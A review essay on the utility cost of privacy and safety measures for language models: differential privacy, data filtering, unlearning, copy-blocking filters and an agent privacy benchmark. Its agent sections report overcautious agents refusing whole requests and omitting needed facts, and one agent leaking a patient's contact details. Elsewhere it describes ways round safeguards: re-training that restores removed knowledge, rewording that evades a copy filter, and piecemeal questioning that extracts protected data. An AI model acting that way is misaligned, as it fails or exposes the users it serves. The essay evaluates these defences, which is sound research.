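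Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using text that a model is more likely to memorise. They used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2's to 13.6%.

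These results don't contradict the guarantee, which treats each copy of a repeated passage as a separate record. If a training procedure protects one record with ε, it protects a group of $k$ records only with $k\varepsilon$. For text that appears five times, ε = 2 becomes 10, and the most that including the text can multiply the probability of an outcome rises from 7.4 to about 22,000.

VaultGemma therefore gives strong protection to text that appears once and much less to text that appears often. Diwan and colleagues could not check which passages were in Google's training data, and a weaker model would probably recite less text even without privacy noise. They also asked VaultGemma for people's contact details 200 times and confirmed that two of the answers were real, but they don't treat this as evidence of memorisation.

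In hospital records, a patient's unusual history may appear in only one note, while a standard consent form appears thousands of times and needs no protection. But if staff copy that history into every later note, it becomes repeated text too.

### Learning new facts

Differential privacy makes some loss of knowledge unavoidable. Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". No training method could reliably teach the model such a fact without weakening the privacy guarantee. But a model could learn a fact that appears in hundreds of records without depending much on any one of them. If private training loses that fact too, the loss comes from the training method rather than the definition of privacy.

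Ramesh and colleagues tested this with invented facts, such as the capital of a made-up country. They trained GPT-2 on 15 passes through a small dataset in which each fact appeared 1 to 60 times per pass. They counted a fact as learned if the model assigned the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

Without privacy noise, a model that already knew English learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none of the facts. A model with random starting weights did worse, learning nothing at ε = 108 or below. (At ε = 1,311, the paper puts the threshold for the model that already knew English at 7 appearances in one place and 30 in another.)

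Losing a fact after 900 appearances is far more than privacy requires, but the experiment's setup made private training unusually difficult. The batch size was 64, and the reported frequencies imply only about 580 training sentences. If the model was the smallest GPT-2, with about 85 million weights left to train, the averaged noise at ε = 13 was about 100 times as long as the longest possible averaged gradient. For VaultGemma, the same calculation gave a ratio of 0.04. The experiment shows that private training can fail badly on a small dataset, but it doesn't establish that models in general stop learning facts below ε = 13.

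### Fine-tuning a model on private data

Many organisations would fine-tune an existing model on their own records, adding noise only during fine-tuning. The model keeps what it learned in ordinary pretraining, so its overall scores fall less, but the pretraining data gets no protection.

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science that were not in the model's earlier training data. They gave the model the title of each article and had it write the article. Another language model split what it wrote into separate claims and checked each one against the real article. The table gives the average share of claims that the real article supported.

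| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At ε = 8, the model scores 6.1 points lower on AI and 2.6 points lower on science than it does without privacy. These losses are large relative to the gains from ordinary fine-tuning, which were 4.8 points on AI and 4.0 on science. Private fine-tuning with ε = 16 kept about a fifth of the AI gain and under two fifths of the science gain. With ε = 8, the AI gain disappeared. An organisation that fine-tunes a model to teach it new facts could therefore lose most of the benefit, even though a general test shows little damage.

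When a private model had not learned a fact, it often made something up. When asked about AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve algorithms, the non-private model correctly called it a model but wrongly described it as a tool for designing molecules. The private model with ε = 16 wrote about a first-person shooter with two types of enemies. The one with ε = 8 also described a video game and added details about a game studio. Some false claims appeared in two or more of a model's articles on the same topic, so checking its answers for consistency won't reliably expose them.

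Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise makes the model spread its predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They found this spreading in GPT-J, and adding more noise to a much simpler word-pair model made it produce more false statements. On articles from GPT-J's original training data, the private versions also spread their predictions more widely but kept the most likely words in a similar order. They were about as accurate on these articles as the non-private version.

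Human review supported the main result. Among the better articles, reviewers found that sources supported 54% of claims without privacy and 32% with ε = 16. The automatic results are less stable. When Ramesh and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to check the science articles, the gap between no privacy and ε = 8 fell to 1.7 points, and it disappeared when they made GPT-J's word choice more random.

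The training settings also differed. The private runs used batches of 4,096 and 20 passes through the data, while the ordinary run used batches of 8 and 15 passes. Large batches are sensible for private training, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Comparing ε = 16 with ε = 8 isolates it better, because the other listed settings are the same. At ε = 8, results were another 2.2 points worse on AI and almost unchanged on science.

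Private pretraining reduced factual accuracy more. On the same test, VaultGemma scored 8.7 points below Gemma 3 on the AI articles and 10.9 points below on the science articles. It did no better than GPT-2 on science, even though GPT-2 came out before those articles existed and VaultGemma had probably trained on them.

### Reducing the loss

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This reduces the noise added for privacy, because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained weights. Training a hundredth as many weights makes the noise a tenth as long. Ramesh and colleagues already used LoRA, so their losses remained even with this improvement.

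Other methods adjust the clipping limit during training. If the limit is too low, clipping removes useful information from many gradients, and if it is too high, the noise is larger than necessary. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these methods. DC-SGD estimates the distribution of gradient lengths with a differentially private histogram. GeoClip uses earlier noisy gradients to choose the directions in which to clip and add noise. Both methods choose their settings from information that differential privacy already protects.

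Khadangi and colleagues' method, RLDP, trains a second program to choose a clipping limit for each part of the model and an overall noise level. It rewards that program for improving the model's predictions while using little of the privacy budget. They tested RLDP on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using hospital records turned into sentences. They report that it lowered perplexity by 5.4% on average and needed 71% fewer steps to match the final results of earlier methods.

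Perplexity may not show whether a model's answers are true. Ramesh and colleagues found that private versions of GPT-J often had lower perplexity than the ordinary version but made more false claims. A hospital that wanted accurate answers would need to test accuracy directly.

RLDP's privacy guarantee may be incomplete. Its controlling program uses gradient lengths and losses from before the noise is added, so its choices depend on private records and could reveal something about them. Khadangi and colleagues' formula for the privacy loss includes the sampling rate, the noise and the number of steps, but no separate term for this information. Unless the proof covers it elsewhere, the comparison with other methods at the same ε may not be fair.

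Ramesh and colleagues make a similar criticism of ANADP, a 2024 method that adds less noise to the weights it identifies as important. It chooses those weights using the same private gradients it is supposed to protect, and its proof doesn't properly account for the smaller noise. ANADP was also not clearly more accurate than ordinary private training, scoring 32.0% on the AI articles with ε = 8, compared with 31.6%.

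A developer can improve the trade-off more safely with better accounting. A tighter proof can show that the same amount of noise gives a smaller ε, so the developer can reach the original ε with less noise. Sinha and colleagues combined a tight accounting method with random batches of fixed size, which added less than 2% in padding.

### Can privacy noise make a model better?

Mivule (2026) reports in *LLM-CEG* that private training improved both privacy and usefulness. He fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model, on 300 artificial patient records. Perplexity on 50 unrelated sentences was 180 after ordinary training, but between 120 and 122 after private training with ε = 8, 2 or 0.5. Mivule suggests that the noise added during private training preserved the model's general language ability by keeping it from fitting the records too closely.

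That explanation is plausible, but the test gives little evidence about whether the private models were useful for their purpose. They learned the patient records less well, with a final training loss of 1.04 at ε = 8 and 6.08 at ε = 0.5, compared with 0.15 without privacy. Mivule didn't report the original model's perplexity on the 50 sentences. If it was about 120, the private models may have kept their general ability mainly because they changed so little.

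Stopping ordinary training earlier might have worked as well as training with differential privacy. After one pass through the records, the non-private model had a loss of 1.00, close to the private model's final loss at ε = 8. Comparing these two models on general text and on new patient records could show whether the noise itself improved the private model. Early stopping would not provide a mathematical privacy guarantee.

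The privacy results are better than Mivule's summary suggests. His attack tried to tell the 300 training records from 200 others. It was right 85.8% of the time against the ordinary model and about 60% of the time against the private ones. Labeling every record as a training record would also be right 60% of the time, so the attack revealed almost nothing about which records the private models were trained on. Mivule counts the 60% as 10 points better than chance because he takes chance to be 50%.

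Another test by Ramesh and colleagues gives some evidence that noise can help. When they fine-tuned GPT-J only on older articles and then asked it about the new AI topics, the private versions scored 36.7% and 37.4%, compared with 32.7% without privacy. The science results show the same pattern, but two of the printed averages are impossibly high given the quartiles beside them. Noise may therefore limit the damage that fine-tuning does to other abilities. When the new AI articles were in the training data, the private versions did worse.

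### When a reported ε misleads

ε differs from the scores in earlier sections because it comes from a proof, and a correctly calculated ε limits what every attack can achieve. Goodhart's law can still apply to the number that a developer reports, because there are ways to make ε look better without giving people more privacy.

The easiest way to make a privacy guarantee look stronger than it is would be to choose a smaller record. Suppose a developer protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens with ε = 2. A patient's file of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, so the limit for the whole file is about ε = 20. Splitting the text into sequences of 512 tokens would double the number of records and raise the file's ε to about 40, while the reported ε stayed at 2. Sinha and colleagues state that VaultGemma protects sequences and that their sampling could include a document up to seven times. Ramesh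 and colleagues are less clear, describing the protected unit in their fine-tuning experiments as a 512-token sequence in some places and a whole document in another.

Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit where the data allows it. This reduces usefulness because the noise is spread over fewer units. If the million records in the earlier example came from 10,000 people, protecting each person rather than each record would raise the lowest achievable noise a hundredfold. Developers therefore have a strong reason to choose a smaller unit.

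A privacy guarantee with a large ε can also sound more protective than it is. At ε = 16, the guarantee allows an outcome to be almost 9 million times as likely with a patient's record as without it. That gives the patient very little assurance, although the model may leak far less than the guarantee allows. At ε = 1,311, the guarantee is meaningless in practice.

δ matters too. Mivule describes the usual practice as setting it well below one divided by the number of records. VaultGemma's training data would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, which gives $0.8 \times 10^{-10}$, slightly less than the reported limit on δ. The definition alone would allow a procedure with that δ to publish about one random sequence in full. DP-SGD doesn't fail in that way, so the practical risk is probably much smaller, but a reader can't tell this from ε and δ alone.

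A company may call a model "private" when only part of its training was. If it added noise only during fine-tuning, the ε does not cover personal details the model memorised in pretraining. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, which is one reason they made all of VaultGemma's training private.

A developer can also lower ε without seeing any improvement in a privacy test. In Mivule's experiment, the attack did no better against a model trained with ε = 8 than against one trained with ε = 0.5, although the stricter setting prevented the model from learning most of what was in the records. The attack was already no better than guessing at ε = 8, so it couldn't have detected any further improvement. The test in the second section would therefore give an $r$ close to 0, but this is weak evidence of a Goodhart effect. The smaller ε protects against stronger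 attacks that Mivule didn't try. Whether that protection is worth the lost learning depends on how sensitive the records are and how long they need to stay private.

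## What does removing knowledge or memorised text cost?

Differential privacy limits the influence of every training record, including records that nobody needs to hide. A developer who knows what a model should not learn or repeat can instead target that material by leaving it out of the training data, suppressing it in the finished model (unlearning), or blocking copied text as the model generates it. These methods have no mathematical guarantee, and each makes the model less useful to different people.

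### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about hazardous biology. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms typical of research in that field. A small classifier then checked the flagged documents and cleared those it classed as harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a short final phase. Using the classifier for the final phase cut the share removed in that phase to 5%.

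O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects chosen as a proxy for knowledge useful in attacks. Guessing at random among four options should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer to the biology questions scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. All scores in the table are percentages.

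| Main phase | Final phase | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options rated separately | MMLU (general knowledge) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 56.1 |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 55.5 |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
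| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |

When each answer option was shown separately, the filtered models did little better than guessing. The strictest filter lowered the general average by half a point, and the other two raised it. There is no obvious reason why filtering out biology would make a model better at guessing the last word of a passage, so some of these differences probably come from chance or from the documents that replaced the removed ones. A loss of a point or two on MMLU could have the same causes. O'Brien and colleagues limit their claim of no net loss to abilities outside biology.

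Filtering increased training computation by between 0.61% and 0.83%. In the version that used more computation, about 70% of the increase went into building the filter, which a developer could reuse. The finished model takes no more time or computation to run than one trained without filtering, unlike a model with classifiers around it.

The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the removed subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards applied after training had withstood. But 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than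 computing, since WMDP and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make. Both can be right, in which case the protection depends mostly on how hard the removed material is to collect.

Developers also filter training data for privacy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate and near-duplicate text to reduce memorisation, and removing sensitive personal details. Removing duplicates should have little effect on usefulness, because the model still trains on one copy, but it may still memorise that copy.

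### What filters take from neighbouring science

Anthropic's experiment removed less harmful knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without documents that a classifier had marked as harmful. Filtering lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% and caused no significant drop on the harmless tests. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the measured knowledge. Some of the remaining score may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests, but much of the harmful knowledge may have survived, which makes the lack of side effects less impressive. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

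Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier with a good score didn't always make a good filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best classifier on artificial documents. But when they added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

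Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to spare nearby subjects by removing individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as the subject to remove, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, and biology as the nearby subject to protect. For the same loss of medical ability, removing words and phrases damaged biology less than removing documents did. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams. It lost a little ability in biology and showed no loss in other sciences or the humanities.

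When Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models distinguished between medical questions and ordinary requests.

The damage can also leave the most dangerous part of a subject unaffected. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chat models learn from text, with and without viral proteins. Filtering out the viral proteins barely changed how well the models predicted non-viral sequences. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, it reduced the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 on average.

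Most of that reduction came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation fell by 0.342. In the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018. Most of the loss in sequence prediction was also on human viruses that Maiwald and colleagues do not class as pathogens of concern. They suggest that performance fell most on retroviruses because the unfiltered models predicted them best. An HIV researcher could therefore lose a useful tool, while the filter did little to reduce performance on some of the viruses that worry biosecurity experts. Restoring what the filter had removed took at most about $80 of computing.

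These models are all much smaller than the best commercial ones, and companies disclose little about their own filtering. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, so the results for biology may not carry over to behaviours such as abusive language.

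### How unlearning works

Developers can try to suppress knowledge in a model they have already trained. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that each step makes the unwanted text less likely. The objective has no built-in stopping point, so the method can ruin the model's other abilities.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method from 2024, weakens the push as it succeeds. It minimises

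$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gave to the unwanted answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_\theta$ is its probability now. Compared with gradient ascent, each example gets the weight $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The weight starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundredth as likely as before, so the method mostly leaves that example alone. To preserve other knowledge, developers add an ordinary training term on text the model should keep:

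$$L=L_{\text{NPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to keeping that knowledge.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activity instead of its answers. It minimises

$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

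Here $h_0(x)$ and $h_\theta(x)$ are one layer's activations before and after the change, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets its length. The first term pushes the activations on unwanted text towards a meaningless pattern. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the activations close to their original values on text the model should keep.

In both methods, the preserving term directly protects only the kind of text the developer puts into it. When Rathi and Radford applied RMU to medicine, they used books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, as the text to keep. Old books would do little to stop damage to a neighbouring science. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) instead uses papers on general biology when it removes hazardous biology.

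### What the unlearning tests measure

TOFU, one of three benchmarks researchers usually use to test unlearning, covers deletion requests for personal information. Developers fine-tune a model on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Forget Quality compares the result with a model never trained on the material to be forgotten. Model Utility combines scores on the remaining invented authors, real authors and facts about the world.

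MUSE covers copyrighted text, with one set from Harry Potter books and one from BBC News (*UnlearningSoup*, 2026). It tests separately whether a model can recite a passage and whether it still retains the information in it. WMDP covers hazardous knowledge, and the version used in *Forget What Comes Next* has 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Models acquire that knowledge in general training, whereas in TOFU and MUSE researchers add the target material shortly before removing it.

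On the TOFU benchmark, older methods often fail to forget. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds that gradient ascent and several related methods miss its forgetting threshold at every size of deletion. A newer method, UNLEARN, meets the threshold at every size and keeps utility close to the original model's. *EvoMU* (2026) reports a method that kept more utility than NPO while forgetting at least as much, so part of the utility lost with NPO is avoidable.

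Utility scores alone can be misleading, because a method can score higher while removing less. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), a method called IDK-AP scored 75.2 for utility after deleting 5% of the authors in the dataset, and the paper's own method scored 74.2. With 10% deleted, the scores were 74.2 and 73.3. The paper's method forgot far more in both cases.

*Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) avoids this problem by considering only versions of the model that keep at least 95% of the original utility, then comparing how much each has forgotten. This is a fair way to compare methods, although the versions compared may still have lost up to 5% of their utility.

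The utility tests are also poor at finding local damage. *BLADE* (2026) lists 117 questions in TOFU's test of world facts, so a model that gets 80% of them right has a standard error of almost 4 points. For WMDP, researchers usually measure utility with MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. O'Brien and colleagues count four of these as biological. If a model's score fell from 60% to 25% in all four and stayed the same elsewhere, its average across subjects would fall by only about 2.5 points. A reader who saw only the average would think the model had suffered a small general loss, even though a biologist would find it useless.

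MUSE measures utility with only 100 questions. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* uses TruthfulQA to measure utility in one experiment, although other researchers report that test as a measure of safety.

### Forgotten, or only hidden?

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared filtering and unlearning on the same models, again with medicine as the target. They also tested their own method, which takes one step of gradient ascent on the removed medical documents after every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data.

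The table shows their results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns give the increase in loss on exam questions compared with an unfiltered model, so a higher number means the model assigns lower probability to the right answers. The last column shows how much medical text was needed to return the model to the unfiltered model's level on medical papers.

| Method | General questions | Biology | Medicine | Text needed to undo it (million tokens) |
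|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during training | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 |

Every method damaged biology knowledge several times more than general knowledge. Token filtering raised the loss on biology about a third as much as the loss on medicine. Rathi and Radford saw only a slight effect on biology exam scores, possibly because a small model's score changes little until it gets many more answers wrong.

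Gradient ascent during training damaged medical knowledge nearly as much as RMU did, with about half the damage to biology knowledge. This advantage depends on model size, and in the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, gradient ascent damaged biology knowledge slightly more than RMU did.

Adding RMU to a filtered model made the increase in loss on medical questions 3.7 times as large, but undoing the result took only about 1.5 times as much text, so most of the measured forgetting was shallow. Researchers have found the same weakness in many unlearning methods. People with access to a model's weights can often recover the suppressed knowledge, and may even do so by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that a related method, circuit breaking, quickly lost its effect when they trained the model further on unrelated, harmless text, while the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology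 stayed the same.

For an open-weight model, a better WMDP score after unlearning can be close to a Goodhart effect, because the model no longer answers the questions correctly but the knowledge remains easy to recover with further training. If a company keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers train the model, the same score reflects more real protection, because outsiders can't recover the knowledge that way.

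A small loss of utility is also ambiguous, because the method may have separated dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge or left most of both in place. Developers should report the utility score together with how hard the removal is to reverse. Even the best method in the table took only 2.09 million tokens to undo, about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

### Blocking copied text

A developer can stop a model from repeating its training text word for word without removing any of its knowledge. By 2022, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an optional filter that withheld suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter and showed why it wasn't enough.

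The MemFree filter checks every token before the model writes it. If the token would complete a sequence of ten tokens on a list drawn from the training data, the model must choose another. To save space, the list contains only sequences that appear at least ten times in that data. GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters, continued more than 12,000 of 30,000 training passages word for word without the filter and four with it. Those four were too rare to be on the list.

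By that measure, the model had almost stopped leaking memorised text. But it often changed a space, a punctuation mark or the spelling of a word, which got the text past the filter, and then continued the memorised passage. Copilot did the same, sometimes without any special effort by the user. MemFree did make the output less similar to the original on average, so it gave some protection, but some of the output would still look like a copy to any reader.

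The filter shows the clearest Goodhart effect among the privacy protections. Exact matches are the measure of how much memorised text the model reproduces, and the filter blocks them but does much less to reduce the reproduction itself. Even without an attacker, the model produces near-copies whenever the filter blocks the most likely next word and the second most likely is almost the same.

Ippolito and colleagues report that the filter takes only about 0.2 milliseconds to check a 50-token passage and has no observable effect on usefulness. To assess usefulness, they counted how many reference answers contained a forbidden sequence, since a model using the filter could not reproduce those answers exactly. They didn't test the quality of the model's answers on ordinary tasks.

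| Task | Answers with a forbidden sequence | Share of all ten-token sequences forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers to reading questions (SQuAD 2.0) | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| News summaries (XSum) | 18.5% | 1.6% |
| Summaries of US bills (BillSum) | 88.6% | 3.0% |
| Summaries of medical papers (PubMed) | 92.3% | 1.7% |
| Descriptions in Russian (WebNLG) | 99.6% | 42.9% |

These are worst cases, since a model can often say the same thing in other words, but it can't reword names. One of the forbidden sequences comes from the title of the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974, and a summary that changed the title would be wrong. Russian speakers are affected most because the model's vocabulary comes from English and splits Russian words into many tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a common phrase.

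Some of this loss is easy to avoid. The compressed list wrongly matches about 1% of sequences by design, which would account for more than half of the matches in the medical summaries. Doubling the list from 1.6 to 3.2 gigabytes would make these false matches a hundred times rarer without letting any more copies through.

Near-copies are harder to prevent than exact ones. Ippolito and colleagues later repeated their test on Pythia, a newer family of models trained on the same text as GPT-Neo. Pythia produced more near-copies than GPT-Neo, and the filter worked slightly less well on it. Tests have since become broader. Google's researchers counted both exact and near-copies when they tested VaultGemma, and MUSE tests whether a model retains the content of a passage it can't recite.

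A filter could also use a broader definition of memorised text. That would fix the proxy but block more legitimate text, turning a Goodhart effect into an ordinary trade-off. Ippolito and colleagues warn that their similarity threshold might cause many false positives if developers used it as a filter, and that there is no sharp line between memorised text and common knowledge.

### Who can get the lost usefulness back?

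Training-data filtering is harder to reverse than Copilot's filter, which users can turn off if they find it too strict. A biologist would have to train the model further to restore what a developer left out, and the developer would have to repeat the whole training run to correct a filter that removed too much.

Supplying documents in the prompt can partly make up for removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about the removed biology when the prompt contained the relevant passage. They suggest that a company could give only trusted users access to a library of such documents. However, the models' ability to use these documents also weakens the protection if anyone can connect the model to a search engine that finds them.

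Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which developers confine sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training. They can then release a public version without that part and keep the complete one for approved users. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos already divide users this way, but they use filters around a shared model instead of removing the knowledge from the public version.

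## What do privacy rules and injection defences cost an AI agent?

Differential privacy and filtering of training data don't protect the data a user gives a model during a task. This matters most for agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and calendars to carry out tasks. An agent often has to share some of its user's data with outsiders to finish a task, and they may ask for more than they need or plant instructions in the text the agent reads.

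### What an agent must share to book an appointment

Suppose a woman asks her agent to book an appointment at a skin clinic to have a mole removed. The agent can read her medical records, email and calendar, and it arranges the visit with a booking agent that the clinic runs.

| Fact | What the agent should do | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| She wants a mole removed | Share | The clinic books the wrong kind of appointment |
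| She is free on Tuesday mornings | Share | She gets no appointment, or one she can't attend |
| She takes a blood thinner | Share | The clinic cancels on the day, or she bleeds more than the doctor expects |
| Her insurance number | Withhold | Someone could use it for false claims |
| Her treatment for depression ten years ago | Withhold | The clinic learns something it has no need to know |
| Her employer | Withhold | An outsider can connect the visit with her job |
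| She sees a divorce lawyer on Wednesdays | Withhold | Her husband might find out |

If the agent withholds too much, the booking usually fails in a way she notices, and she can supply the missing fact herself. She may never find out about a leak, and she can't undo it. The blood thinner is an exception, since that omission may go unnoticed until she is at the clinic.

### How much agents share and withhold

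*POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 7,852 artificial cases of this kind in ten domains, including medicine, recruitment and finance. The tested model gets a document, a task and a privacy policy. Another model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, plays the outsider and tries to obtain both the facts the task needs and the protected ones. The policies range from a list of forbidden fields to rules that conflict with the task, and the attacks from one direct request to a conversation that gradually moves towards private details.

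A program searches the conversation for each fact and computes

$$\text{privacy} = 1-\frac{\text{protected facts revealed}}{\text{all protected facts}},\qquad \text{utility}=\frac{\text{needed facts shared}}{\text{all needed facts}}.$$

The overall score is the average of the privacy and utility scores, so a high score on one can offset a low score on the other. Utility measures the share of needed facts the agent passes on, not whether it completes the task. If the woman's agent told the clinic everything it needed except when she was free, and revealed nothing private, it would score 100% for privacy and 67% for utility, but she would have no appointment. A typical case has about four needed facts, so a model that shared each one 90% of the time, independently, would share all four in only about 66% of cases.

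| Model | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 99.3 | 89.9 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9 | 85.3 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 95.3 | 86.4 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 74.7 | 86.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 98.9 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Apertus-70B | 57.8 | 82.4 | 70.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 46.3 | 78.1 | 62.2 |

The frontier models withheld more than 99% of protected facts. Llama-3.3-70B leaked almost as little but left out a quarter of the facts the task needed. Apertus-70B, which is the same size, shared more of the needed facts but revealed 42% of the protected ones.

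More capable models were better at withholding private information, but they didn't share more of what the task needed. Across 20 models, scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, had a correlation of 0.75 with privacy and −0.29 with utility. The 95% interval for the utility correlation runs from −0.65 to 0.08, so there may be no relationship. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning helps a model identify what to withhold, but they note that companies with capable models may simply train them more carefully.

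The way the outsider asked mattered more than the kind of policy. Models kept 90% of protected facts from an outsider who asked for everything in one message, but only 66% from one who asked a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question can look harmless, but the answers add up. If the clinic's agent asks whether the woman's Wednesday commitment is work, then whether it is medical, two truthful answers of "no" reveal a lot.

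Utility also varied with the attack. Models shared 84% of needed facts in gradual conversations, and about 76% when the outsider asked for everything at once or tried to override the policy. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation of utility across the five attacks was about 25 percentage points. Models like this probably refuse the whole request when part of it looks suspicious. If so, a patient could fail to get an appointment just because the clinic's booking form is badly designed and asks for more than it needs.

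### What the fact counter misses

The program matches wording, so it can miss a paraphrased leak. In one of Zheng and colleagues' transcripts, the protected facts include a customer's address in Geneva, the last digits of an American Express card and the five times the customer had contacted support that month. The model scored 100% for privacy even though it told the outsider that the customer was in Switzerland, had paid with an Amex card and had contacted support several times that month.

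A medical transcript shows a worse failure, which the program did catch. The model repeatedly refused to disclose a patient's details, then suggested that the outsider contact the patient and gave the patient's email address and phone number. By the end it had revealed all six protected facts. It also got credit for only two of the three needed facts, apparently because the program checked for "seasonal allergies" and the model listed congestion, sneezing and itchy eyes instead.

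### Is the loss avoidable?

Zheng and colleagues write that several models' high scores on both privacy and utility suggest the trade-off is "not fundamental". GLM-5.1 scores better than Llama on both, so Llama's level of privacy doesn't require its loss of utility, and a developer can improve both by switching models. But comparing models doesn't show what would happen if someone made GLM-5.1 stricter. The main results also include no run without a privacy policy, so it isn't clear how many needed facts GLM-5.1 left out because of caution and how many it would have omitted anyway.

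In a small experiment, Zheng and colleagues added PrivacyChecker, a program that makes a model check whether information is appropriate to share, to three weak models. Ministral-3-3B's privacy score rose from 48.3% to 75.8% and its utility fell from 82.3% to 79.6%, so it lost about one point of utility for every ten points of privacy it gained. Privacy rose by 6 points for Apertus-70B and 10 points for SmolLM3-3B, and both models' utility rose slightly.

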